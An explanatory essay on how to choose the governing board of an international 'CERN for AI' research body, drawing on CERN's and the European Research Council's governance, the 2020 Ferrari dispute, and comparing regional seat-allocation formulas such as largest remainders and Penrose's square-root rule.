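# Choosing the governing board of a scientist-led international AI research body

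## What the body would do and what its board decides

An international AI research body pools money, computers and researchers from several countries to study or build artificial intelligence. Most proposals for one are called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European countries set up at Geneva in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines alone. Any such body needs a board to set its direction and to appoint and oversee its director. The board has to understand the science and make decisions that people in competing countries can accept. Who could meet both requirements depends a good deal on what the body is for.

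### Research, assessment and regulation

"An international body for AI" can mean several things. A research body, such as CERN, does or funds research. An assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is a group of experts that reviews existing research for governments but does none of its own. A regulator makes rules or checks that others follow them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it inspects nuclear plants.

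People confuse a shared research body with an inspectorate partly because CERN and the IAEA both date from the 1950s and writers on AI cite both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Proposals in that debate range from an inspectorate to a shared laboratory to a new Manhattan Project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an agency modelled on the IAEA oversee AI and that a separate American-led partnership of allied governments and companies develop it. That separation seems right, since an institution that both trained the most powerful models and policed them would be inspecting itself.

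At the end of 2026, the United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses AI. Regulation is mostly national or regional, as with the European Union's AI Act, and a worldwide regulator is still only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international schemes for controlling AI's computing power were "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and relied on technology, such as meters built into chips, that was not yet good enough. Roughly 400 scientists asked for an oversight body, not a research body, in an open letter reported in October in Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Research is also not among the stated aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation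 Organization* (2026).

The closest thing to an international AI research body is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a planned non-profit laboratory backed by seven European countries. The French presidency announced it on 2 December in the press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The lab will combine publicly funded computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

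### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

The most modest version of the body would give academics computers and models to work with. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants governments to pay for frontier AI systems (the most capable of their day) that any researcher could use. Everyone would get a free basic allowance, and projects that needed large amounts of computing would apply for more. Koukoulopoulos is a mathematician, and his reasons come from recent events in his field. Researchers who type unpublished ideas into a company's system want a guarantee that the ideas will not reappear under someone else's name. Companies benefit from fast, spectacular results, but a theorem is most useful to mathematicians once they have digested it. The strongest models are also not for sale. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with an internal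 model more capable than any it offered the public.

Some of this exists already. Europe runs a shared supercomputer programme, which Canada is to join (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The European Commission has also invited bids for up to seven very large computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money, and has called its AI plans "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who chair and deputy-chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They argue that CERN worked because it had a treaty that bound governments to fund it for decades, independence from industry and from any one country, and a single site where people from all the member states worked together and then took home what they had learned. Supercomputers and grants, they say, provide none of this.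 They have a point on governance, at least, because a computing network needs a committee to share out machine time but doesn't need a board to decide what to research.

A second version would study the safety of AI models without building the most powerful ones. Elliot Jones described it in a 2024 essay for Chatham House, the London policy institute. The body would produce benchmarks for how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets that reveal harmful bias, all of which companies have little reason to supply. It would need its own computers and, more awkwardly, access to the companies' models and training data. Jones acknowledges that the body would depend on the companies for information about their best systems, that researchers who want to work on those systems might go elsewhere, and that the companies could capture the body meant to examine them.

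The most ambitious version of the body would build frontier models itself. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, asks for €35 billion over three years so that Europe can train its own frontier models and treat trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage suggests a single civilian project that would pool resources from many countries and companies, though he is "not totally sure" that it is the right overall plan. EFAI also belongs in this group because it is meant to work on frontier models and make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. Its initial funding is a little over €1 billion, about 3% of what CFG asked for.

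### CERN's governance

All three versions borrow CERN's name, and their advocates often mean to borrow its constitution too. CERN is governed by a council of states, whose members are delegates who vote as their governments instruct. It now has 25 member states. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state has one vote and may send up to two delegates to the Council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government's administration and the other represents national scientific interests, though the Convention does not specify these roles.

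Each state contributes in proportion to its national income, on a scale the Council revises every three years, but all states' votes count equally. A state that owes more than two years' dues can lose its vote. The Council decides ordinary business by simple majority, though in practice it tries to get close to unanimity. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting. Starting a major new programme requires two-thirds of all member states, present or not, and admitting a new member requires all of them to agree.

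The Council appoints a Director-General, usually for five years, by a two-thirds majority of all member states, and can dismiss them by the same majority. The Director-General runs the laboratory, proposes the other directors, and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

The part of CERN most like a board of eminent scientists is the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council. According to CERN's governance page, the Council appoints the committee's members "on the basis of scientific eminence without reference to nationality", and some come from outside the member states. CERN's *Membership of the Scientific Policy Committee* lists, for example, a physicist from Japan who served from 2019 to 2024. Eminence was the standard from the start. CERN's *Welcome to the Scientific Policy Committee*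 reports that four of the eight members in 1954 were Nobel laureates and a fifth became one later.

The committee's current terms of reference, in force since November 2023, omit the phrase about nationality but keep its substance (CERN, 2023). Members serve as individuals, not on behalf of a government or employer, for a single four-year term, and cannot also serve in a member state's delegation to the Council. Until 2023 the committee largely chose its own successors, since a candidate needed the support of two-thirds of the existing members. Now a seven-member selection committee proposes one candidate for each vacancy, considering the range of expertise, and the Council appoints them. Four of the seven are former office-holders, including the last President of the Council and the last Director-General, and the Scientific Policy Committee picks the other three.

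Advocates of a scientist-led body tend not to mention how little this CERN committee can decide. It sets its own procedure and creates its own working groups, but on everything else it only makes recommendations. CERN is therefore a good precedent for choosing scientists regardless of nationality, but not for putting them in charge. European plans for AI have mostly kept this division between expert advice and control. The European Commission has been looking for academics to give independent advice on RAISE, its programme for AI in science, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes two boards of independent experts to oversee the mission and the release of models, with member countries keeping ultimate control.

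### What the board decides

A board with real power over an AI research body would choose its director, set its research programme, budget and safety limits, and decide what it publishes and who can use its machines and models. Someone stands to gain or lose from each of these decisions.

CERN's treaty confines the organisation to high-energy particles and closely related work, which leaves its Council little room to debate whether to build accelerators at all, rather than which one to build. An AI body's research programme would have no such limit. The same computers could test models for dangerous abilities, help mathematicians, or train a rival to the American and Chinese systems, and a board drawn from any one of these fields would probably think its own the most promising. Governments' priorities differ too. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation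 Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international AI institutions and instruments on an index that adds up their emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts their emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and the statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies scored +2. The exact figures deserve little weight because they rest on the researchers' reading of official texts, some of them statements of intent and others finished laws. But the gap is wide enough to give a government reason to ask where the board's members come from, even if they are excellent scientists.

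The choice of director affects how the programme is carried out day to day, because the director hires staff and decides how they spend their time between board meetings. Board members will know the strong candidates in their own circles, so a candidate from a country or discipline with nobody on the board may never be discussed.

Budget disputes are over who pays and where the money is spent. The Centre for Future Generations proposes one central site for researchers and one to five sites for computers, and every member country will want to host something. Private donors may also attach conditions to their money. CERN's Director-General may accept gifts only if no condition attached to them conflicts with the organisation's purposes. A laboratory with hundreds of millions of euros in company commitments will need a board that can refuse such conditions, which is a good reason to ask how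 many board members have worked for those companies.

Access to large amounts of computing can shape a researcher's career. If researchers must apply for it, someone has to rank the applications, and those turned down will want to know who that was. Koukoulopoulos describes how Julia Stadlmann worked for two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers, and how AI-assisted efforts overtook her result within days. A young mathematician in that position has a direct interest in whether the board reserves any access for people like her, and so do universities in countries with few large computers.

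CERN does no work for military requirements and makes its results generally available. An AI body would need to think carefully before adopting the same rule, because a model cannot be recalled once it is published. The Centre for Future Generations wants openness where it is responsible and security where it is necessary, so the board would have to decide when each applies. Academics will mostly press for release. A company that has lent its model for testing will worry about copies, and a defence ministry may not want the results released.

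The board's most far-reaching decisions are about safety limits, such as whether to train a certain model, when to stop, and who may have access to it. A mistake could harm people in countries that never joined. Too much caution also harms a government that paid in order to catch up with the leaders. Limits can also look like an attempt to gain an advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux et al., as summarised by Hatz, conclude that rivals will not regard an AI scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Even a good safety rule would invite the same suspicion if one country's scientists predominated on the board.

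### Representation, legitimacy and trust

People who ask for a "representative" board may mean either of two things. Descriptive representation means that members resemble the people they stand for, for example in nationality or sex. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, takes this idea nearly to its limit, with a citizens' assembly that would mirror the diversity of humanity. Substantive representation means that members advance the interests of the people they stand for, whether or not they resemble them.

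"Legitimacy" is also ambiguous. It can mean the board's right to decide, which might come from a treaty and a proper procedure, or the belief among those affected that the board has that right. Trust, by contrast, is the willingness to rely on the board's judgement without checking it.

Suppose thirty governments sign a treaty and appoint a board by the rules it sets. One member grew up in Kenya and has spent twenty years at an AI company in California. Her presence gives Kenya descriptive representation. She then votes in good faith to reserve the computers for large teams with a long record of results, and Kenyan universities get almost nothing. A Norwegian member who voted for many small grants did more for those universities, and so gave them substantive representation on this question. The board had the right to decide either way, and Kenyan scientists may accept that. But if they learned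 that the member from Kenya still held shares in her old company, they would have good reason to stop trusting what the board tells them.

The UN's scientific panel has already faced doubts about its independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. That objection would have been just as strong however correctly the UN had made the appointments.

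## Scientists, governments or both: settling who sits on the board

Before anyone nominates a candidate, the founding states have to decide whether board members will speak for themselves or for their governments. A delegate takes instructions from her government even if she is a scientist, whereas a scientist who sits as an individual takes none, and no ministry can replace her because it disliked her vote. Hoos and Irgens think CERN's pairs of delegates, one scientific and one political, balance the two sides, but each pair shares a single vote, so a physicist cannot outvote her own ministry.

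### The case for scientists

Most decisions a research body's board makes are judgements about research. The board has to tell a promising line of work from a fashionable one before there are results, and when a project fails, it has to judge whether the director's explanation is plausible. Government officials can ask for advice, but then they have to judge the advisers, which takes much the same knowledge.

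Scientists who take no instructions can also support work that no government is asking for. The usual example is the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's fund for research that scientists propose themselves. Its president, Maria Leptin, argues that freedom from current political priorities is key to its record of Nobel-winning science, according to Science|Business, a research-policy news service. She was asking for more independence at the time, so she had an interest in making that argument.

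Autonomy is also supposed to attract good people. Mostafa Shawrav, who runs an association of researchers who have held EU fellowships, told Science|Business that Europe's research programmes need it to keep drawing top talent. CFG points out that the EU's AI Office has struggled to recruit well-known leaders and technical staff, while Britain's AI Safety Institute quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles. Because the British institute is part of a government, the comparison suggests that the link between autonomy and recruitment is weaker than it sounds. Pay and quick hiring probably matter more to most recruits than who sits on the board, although a researcher with several offers may well ask who will choose the projects.

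The last argument is continuity. Research programmes outlive governments, and a board with staggered terms does not change all at once after an election. Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University, used this reasoning against a plan to shorten the ERC president's term, telling Science|Business that there was "absolutely no reason" to do so when the research is long-term (*Experts defend ERC from Commission overreach in FP10*). But CERN has lasted seventy years under a council of states, mostly because of its funding treaty. A board of scientists without such a treaty could lose its budget at the next election.

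Judgement and independence are therefore the better reasons for choosing scientists.

### The case for governments

CFG wants national political representatives on the board of its proposed European "CERN for AI" and rejects a board of scientists, industry leaders or EU staff. It argues that AI is already political and that the structure should show this openly instead of presenting "a politically neutral face, opening the way for backdoor influence".

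Suppose a minister wants the laboratory to favour a company at home. On a board of government representatives, someone has to argue for this in front of the other countries, and voters know who is responsible. If the board consists of scientists, the minister can privately pressure a member whose university depends on the ministry's grants.

Governments also answer for the money, since voters can remove a government that wastes billions on computers but have no such power over a professor. Marc Lemaître, the European Commission's head of research, objected on similar grounds when members of the European Parliament proposed expert councils to guide other parts of the EU's research programme. Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course* reports that he said such councils would undermine the Commission's "financial accountability". He was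 defending his own department's powers, but someone does have to be accountable for the spending.

In CFG's design, each state nominates one representative, who needs a supermajority's approval to take the seat. CFG expects this to produce members with broad support. The rule would also let a minority of countries block a rival's nominee, which cannot happen at CERN, where each state sends its own delegates. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it has invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties.

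This board would appoint the executive director and could replace them. It would set the terms of membership and approve any large decision to scale up a research programme or release a model. Strategic changes, such as admitting new kinds of members, could require separate supermajorities of the full members and the founders. Companies would advise but not vote. CFG also suggests penalties for states that break the rules, from suspending their vote to expelling them.

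Two boards of independent experts would report to the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the work still served the laboratory's purpose, publish parts of its audits free from management's influence, and advise on the first research programmes. It would also draft a plan for tightening governance as AI advances, for instance by requiring another approval before the laboratory releases a very powerful model. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. CERN's science committee gave up a similar practice in 2023. The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend whether to expand a programme or release a model. It would also help write the laboratory's safety and security rules and then check that staff followed them.

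CFG acknowledges that, under its proposal, countries with too much influence over funding might favour projects that help their domestic industries. It lists the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for new technology companies, among the public bodies that political interference has hampered. To prevent this, CFG would keep politicians out of daily business. They would receive quarterly reports, and the executive director would hire and dismiss the other directors without consulting the politicians.

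The argument about backdoor influence is a good reason to give governments a visible place on the board, but a weaker reason to give them every seat, because such influence is possible whoever sits on the board. A minister who loses a vote on a political board can still telephone the director. CFG's experts, who understand the models best, also could not stop a release that the politicians wanted.

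### A body for each

In April 2025 the UN was still drafting the rules for its scientific panel on AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed separate bodies for governments and scientists. The UN's draft already included a 40-member advisory committee, but its members would have served in a personal capacity. The proposal would instead give those seats to states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms.

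Fifteen to 20 independent experts would sit alongside the states, serving renewable two-year terms. The UN Secretary-General's office would propose a complete list of experts for the states to approve. Current employees of governments or companies, and consultants they paid significant sums, could not join the expert committee, but former employees could. The experts would appoint and lead four working groups, each of which could include up to three specialists with outside ties. The experts would also hear from companies and campaigners through separate advisory councils.

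The experts would write an annual report. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the states, or 27 of the 40. Fourteen states could therefore protect a finding that the other 26 disliked. But adopting the report would also take two-thirds, so fourteen states could block the whole report. The working groups' own reports would limit the damage, because they would appear as public drafts without a vote by the states.

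Morse and colleagues deliberately give politics a role. They argue that governments are more likely to publicise a report and act on it if they have approved it, and that the consensus process used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would be too slow for an annual report. They cite as a precedent the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission.

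A research body could adopt much of this. States could approve a slate of scientists without bargaining over each name. A rule that the experts' proposal stands unless two-thirds of the states overrule it would protect a research programme as effectively as it protects the wording of a paragraph.

The footnotes that let a report include conflicting opinions would not work for a laboratory, which must either train a model or not. A government that thinks the training dangerous would gain little from recording its objection. It would need something stronger, such as a right to demand a second safety review before work starts. A failed vote would also do more harm than it does on an assessment panel, where it means losing a report. A laboratory cannot pay its staff without an approved programme and budget. The research programme should therefore take effect unless the states reject it, and the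 old budget should continue until they agree a new one.

Excluding everyone with current ties to industry would also harm a research body more than a body that only reviews published work. University scientists can do that review well, but much of the experience of training frontier models is inside companies.

### The European Research Council as a test

The ERC has let scientists direct a large public research budget since 2007. Its governing body, the Scientific Council, consists of the president and 21 other scientists and scholars, all serving in a personal capacity. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/764* (2021), they set the ERC's strategy, its work programme and its methods for judging proposals. The European Commission formally adopts the work programme. It may depart from the programme only if it thinks the programme breaks the Decision, and it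 must give reasons. "It's the Scientific Council, and nobody else who sets that," Leptin says in Science|Business' *The head of the EU’s most prestigious research funding body*.

The Commission keeps considerable powers. It appoints the members and the president, although the Scientific Council must approve both the process for recruiting the president and the candidate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 May 2021 establishing the European Research Council* (2021) allows the Commission to end a member's term early "in duly justified cases", and establishes the ERC only until the end of 2027. A separate agency administers the grants.

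Even so, the scientists on the ERC's Scientific Council can decline to follow the Commission's guidance, which tells applicants for research money to declare any use of AI in their proposals. In October 2025 the Council discussed how this differed from its own position and decided not to require the declaration, according to the minutes of the ERC's *101st plenary meeting* (2025).

The 2021 law also covers the European Innovation Council, which allows a rough comparison. That body's board of 15 to 20 entrepreneurs, investors and researchers only advises the Commission on the work programme, and CFG cites the Innovation Council as a warning about political interference. One pair of institutions is weak evidence, particularly as governments have more reason to interfere in payments to companies than in grants to historians. But the comparison should worry CFG, because its own expert boards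 would also do little more than advise.

### The Ferrari dispute

The ERC's division of powers came under strain in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Mauro Ferrari, a researcher and entrepreneur, became ERC president on 1 January 2020. On 27 March all 19 active members of the Scientific Council voted to ask him to resign, and he resigned on 7 April. Ferrari did not deny the vote when he answered the council's charges, but he and the council gave quite different reasons for his departure.

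In his resignation statement, which Science|Business (2020) reprinted, Ferrari said he had called for a special ERC programme against Covid-19. The Scientific Council unanimously rejected the idea because the ERC lets researchers choose their own subjects. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen then asked him for ideas on the pandemic, and he said that working directly with her caused "an internal political thunderstorm". He wrote that he had "lost faith in the system itself".

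The Scientific Council replied the next day that it had asked him to resign for other reasons. The ERC's *Resignation of Mauro Ferrari* (2020) said that he did not appreciate what the ERC was for, missed many important meetings and spent long periods in the United States. It also said that he had pursued his own initiatives within the Commission without consulting his colleagues, and had appeared to put outside work, some of it commercial, ahead of the ERC. On Covid-19, it said that the ERC did not issue calls for research on set topics, and that the Commission's research department was already developing programmes that did. More than 50 ERC projects, worth about €100 million, were also contributing to the response.

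Ferrari (2020), in *Mauro Ferrari’s full response to ERC scientific council’s statement*, rejected all four charges. He said that he had never missed a required meeting, that his contract was for 80% of his time, and that the Commission had approved all his outside activities in advance. He said he had written the pandemic plan at von der Leyen's direct request, and that it concerned public health, not the ERC. He also described his original proposal more mildly than in his resignation statement, which said he had moved that the ERC "should establish a special program". In the response, he said he had only suggested a meeting to discuss whether to have one.

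Third parties support some of this. The Commission confirmed that Ferrari's contract made him one of its special advisers. Christian Ehler, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the research programme, sided with the scientists, saying that Ferrari had spent more time in the United States than in Brussels and that his proposal contradicted the ERC's legal basis. It is harder to settle whether Ferrari neglected the job, since a president can keep to his contract and still disappoint his colleagues. He asked for the contract and the meeting records to be made public.

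The contract explains much of the quarrel. The Commission employed Ferrari, but the board he chaired expected him to act on its behalf. When von der Leyen asked for a plan, he could have consulted his colleagues on the board first, but he seems to have thought that only his employer mattered. An AI research body could avoid this by having its board both choose and employ the director. The ERC's next president must spend at least 80% of their working time on ERC duties in Brussels, according to The Brussels Times' *Independent panel to shortlist future European Research Council leader* (2026). This requirement addresses the complaint about absence but not the problem of divided loyalty.

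The Scientific Council's refusal of a Covid-19 programme can count for or against boards of scientists. Its members held to the ERC's purpose under great pressure, and the EU lost little because other funds could pay for directed research. But an AI laboratory might be the only place where its member countries had enough computing power to study a dangerous new model. If its scientists declined to change course in an emergency, those countries could not get the work done elsewhere. Governments would want the power to redirect some of the work, and the treaty should specify how many of them must agree and how long the redirection can last.

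### Where the ERC's independence comes from

In July 2025 the Commission proposed doubling the ERC's budget from 2028 while cutting the president's term from four years to two. The Scientific Council's minutes also record concern about plans to bring the ERC under the Commission's corporate policies and to end administrative support for its vice-presidents. The scientists had expected such problems and in June had asked for a permanent, standalone structure with its own regulation.

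In June 2026 national governments took their side, agreeing a negotiating position that kept the four-year term, as the Parliament's lead negotiators also wanted. According to the European University Association (EUA), the governments' text also loosened the tie between the ERC's work programmes and the Commission's policy priorities. The governments asked for more control over other parts of the research programme, but they thought the ERC worked better when left alone.

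That is encouraging for a scientist-led AI body, but it also shows how exposed the ERC is each time its founding law comes up for renewal. It would be safer to set out the board's powers in a treaty that no single executive could rewrite.

The ERC is a good test of whether scientists can run a research programme, but a much weaker test of whether they should decide alone to release a powerful model. A mistaken release can't be undone, whereas if the Scientific Council backs a poor project, the EU loses the grant and can choose better in the next competition.

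### Dividing the decisions

The best arrangement is probably a board of scientists serving in a personal capacity, with a separate council of states that holds a short, fixed list of powers. This answers most of CFG's objection, since governments would exert their influence in the open, and it leaves the research to people who can judge it. Decisions about dangerous models would need the consent of both the board and the council, which would make the body slower than a company.

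| Decision | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget and length of commitment | Governments | They raise the money and answer to voters for it |
| Admission, suspension and expulsion of member states | Governments | These are questions of foreign policy and security |
| Research programme and methods of judging proposals | Scientists; two-thirds of the states can overrule them | The work requires scientific judgement, and the ERC shows that scientists can do it |
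| Access to computers | Scientists, within any shares that governments reserve in advance | Ranking projects is a scientific task; helping countries with few computers is a political choice |
| Appointment and dismissal of the director | Scientists, who also employ the director | Ferrari's contract with the Commission divided his loyalties |
| Publication of ordinary results | Scientists | Governments have little reason to intervene, and delay harms researchers |
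| Training or release of a potentially dangerous model | Both; either can refuse | Scientists can assess the danger, but governments must answer for the risk to the public |
| Redirection of research in an emergency | Governments, by two-thirds and for a fixed period; scientists design the work | A board may hold to its usual programme when no other institution can respond |

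## Dividing the seats among countries

Even if board members take no instructions from governments, governments will count how many of their own scientists sit on the board. Most would probably agree that countries should share the seats equally, but "equally" can mean the same number for every state or every region, or shares in proportion to population, number of researchers or money paid in. Each of these is a seat formula, a rule for dividing the seats, and each produces a different board.

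### Equal regions or equal states

Suppose the board has 20 seats and every UN member state has joined the research body. For elections, the UN sorts its 193 members into five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and "Western European and other States".

The UN regional groups come from postwar diplomacy and have little to do with AI. Asia-Pacific includes China, India, Japan and Tuvalu, while Australia and Canada are in the Western group. According to the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, the United States belongs to no group but counts as Western for elections. Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and Western groups and also counts as Western for elections, so *Self-designated regional groups at United Nations Headquarters* gives 54 or 55 members for Asia-Pacific and 28 or 29 for the Western group. For elections,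 there are 54 African states, 54 Asia-Pacific, 23 Eastern European, 33 Latin American and Caribbean, and 29 Western.

The simplest formula gives each group four seats. The UN-backed panel on biodiversity does much the same, with five experts from each region. The formula is easy to explain, and no group can complain that another has more seats. But Eastern Europe has about 330 million people and Asia-Pacific about 4.76 billion, so each Eastern European seat would represent about 83 million people and each Asia-Pacific seat almost 1.2 billion.

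Dividing the seats by number of states gives Africa and Asia-Pacific six each, Eastern Europe two, and the other two groups three each. The UN's Human Rights Council, whose members are states, divides its 47 seats among the regions exactly as this formula would. On the UN's Economic and Social Council, which has 54 seats, the Western group has 13, although the formula would give it only eight, and Asia-Pacific has 11 instead of 15. Governments negotiated those numbers decades ago, and they don't follow any formula.

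### Seats by population

Seats in proportion to population would treat people equally, whichever country they live in. The difficulty is that exact shares are almost never whole numbers. The usual remedy is the method of largest remainders, which works as follows:

1. Divide the total population by the number of seats. About 8.3 billion people and 20 seats make 415 million people per seat.
2. Divide each region's population by that figure to get its exact share. Africa's 1.58 billion people come to 3.81 seats.
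3. Give each region the whole number in its share, so that Africa gets three. This fills 17 of the 20 seats.
4. Give the remaining three seats, one each, to the regions with the largest fractions left over.

| Regional group | Population (millions) | Exact share | Whole seats | Fraction left over | Final seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,580 | 3.81 | 3 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 4,760 | 11.47 | 11 | 0.47 | 11 |
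| Eastern Europe | 330 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 670 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 960 | 2.31 | 2 | 0.31 | 2 |

Asia-Pacific would have a majority of the board. Scientists from China, India, Japan and Iran who serve in a personal capacity are unlikely to vote together, which makes that majority less worrying. But it would be hard to persuade the governments of the Western group to accept it, because they would have two seats and would probably provide much of the funding.

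### Penrose's square roots

In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally. His reasoning starts with the chance that one person's vote decides a national ballot, which happens only if everyone else splits evenly. If a country has N voters and each votes yes or no as if tossing a fair coin, that chance is about √(2/(πN)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 for one million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million.

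The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but each is still one-tenth as likely to decide their country's vote. For citizens of both countries to have the same influence on an international decision, the larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times as much voting power as the smaller's. In general, a delegate's power should grow with the square root of the population.

The rule gives Africa four seats, Asia-Pacific eight, Eastern Europe two, and the other two groups three each when applied to the populations of the five regions. But Penrose was thinking of countries, so a stricter version takes the square root of each country's population before adding up the region. This helps regions with many medium-sized countries. With populations in millions, four countries of 25 million each count for 20 in total, while one country of 100 million counts for 10. Under this version, Africa's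 share rises to about six seats, while Asia-Pacific's falls to seven and Latin America's to two.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the formula assumes that votes in large countries are closer to a tie than votes in small ones, as they would be if voters tossed coins. Real voters follow parties and the news, so this is not reliably true. Second, the scientists on this board are not elected and are not supposed to vote as a national majority wants. Square roots may still be a reasonable compromise, but Penrose's proof does not make them the fair answer for this board. They are also hard to explain to the public. Poland proposed square-root voting for the Council of the European Union in 2007, and the other governments rejected it.

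### Seats by AI research

A research body might instead give seats to the regions that do the most research. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, sorts the AI publications of 2024 by World Bank region. East Asia and the Pacific produced 26%, Europe and Central Asia 14%, South Asia and North America 8% each, the Middle East and North Africa 4%, Latin America 1.2% and sub-Saharan Africa 0.8%. The remaining 37% came from authors whose location the database did not record.

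Turning this into seats takes some guesswork because the World Bank's regions do not match the UN's groups. The estimate here excludes papers of unknown origin and assumes that Eastern European states produce a quarter of the output of Europe and Central Asia, and that African states produce a third of the output of the Middle East and North Africa. On that basis, Asia-Pacific gets 12 seats, the Western group six, Africa and Eastern Europe one each, and Latin America none. The World Bank also counts Australia, New Zealand and Israel with their neighbours, and moving them to the Western group could give it one of Asia-Pacific's seats.

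The choice of data matters more than these assumptions. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts China's share of AI publications in 2025 at 35.9%, against 12.4% for the European Union, 12.0% for the United States and 9.8% for India. Stanford HAI puts China's share in 2024 at 17.8%. Both took their data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. Part of the gap arises because Stanford HAI's total includes papers of unknown origin. Without them, China's share rises to 29%. The two also differ in what they classify as AI, and Hung splits the credit for a joint paper among the authors' countries, whereas Stanford HAI gives each country full credit.

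Such counts have other limitations. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only papers with an English title or abstract, and the underlying databases omit many Chinese journals. It also assigns authors to the country where they work, not the one they come from. If an American university hires an Ethiopian researcher, her papers add to the American total and would count in the United States' favor under a seat formula based on these figures.

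Paper counts are also a poor guide to who builds the most advanced systems. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Allocating seats in proportion to these models would give the Western group 12 and Asia-Pacific eight, roughly the reverse of the result for papers. The United States and China could each cite respectable data for the measure that favored it. Africa and Latin America would get almost no seats under either measure.

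Countries' shares of research output also change quickly. Hung found that China's share of publications rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. A treaty that fixed seats by research output in 2000 would have been badly out of date within a decade or two.

### Who gains and who loses

| Formula | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Eastern Europe | Latin America and Caribbean | Western Europe and others |
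|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal regions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of states | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Population | 4 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Square root of each region's population | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Square roots added country by country | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AI publications (estimate) | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Giving each region the same number of seats would hurt Asia-Pacific most, because it has 57% of the world's people and would get only a fifth of the seats. Eastern Europe would gain the most, since no other formula gives it more than two seats. Latin America also does best with equal regional shares, and it could get no seats if they depended on research. African governments should prefer formulas based on the number of states in each region. The Western group gets more than four seats only if the formula gives weight to research or money.

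The best choice is probably a mixed formula that gives each region two seats and divides the other ten by population. Africa would get four seats, Asia-Pacific eight, Eastern Europe two and each of the other regions three, the same as in an allocation based on the square roots of the regions' populations. A minister could explain the mixed formula to a parliament in one sentence, and every region would be guaranteed representation on the board.

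Board members need expertise, but a regional formula is a crude way to get it. The founders can instead require a strong research record of every member, wherever she comes from, and the eight Asia-Pacific members could include leading researchers from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Western governments might object that three seats are too few for a group that includes the country with the most notable AI models, but they would also have a say over the budget and dangerous models through the council of states.

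All this assumes that nearly every country joins. A body with seven European backers, like EFAI, would have no use for the UN's groups and would have to apply its formula directly to countries.

### Why no way of rounding is perfect

Largest remainders has a strange defect, which the population figures above happen to show. On an 18-seat board, Latin America would get two seats. Add a 19th seat, with no change in anyone's population, and it would get only one:

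| Board size | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Eastern Europe | Latin America and Caribbean | Western Europe and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seats | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 seats | 4 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 seats | 4 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

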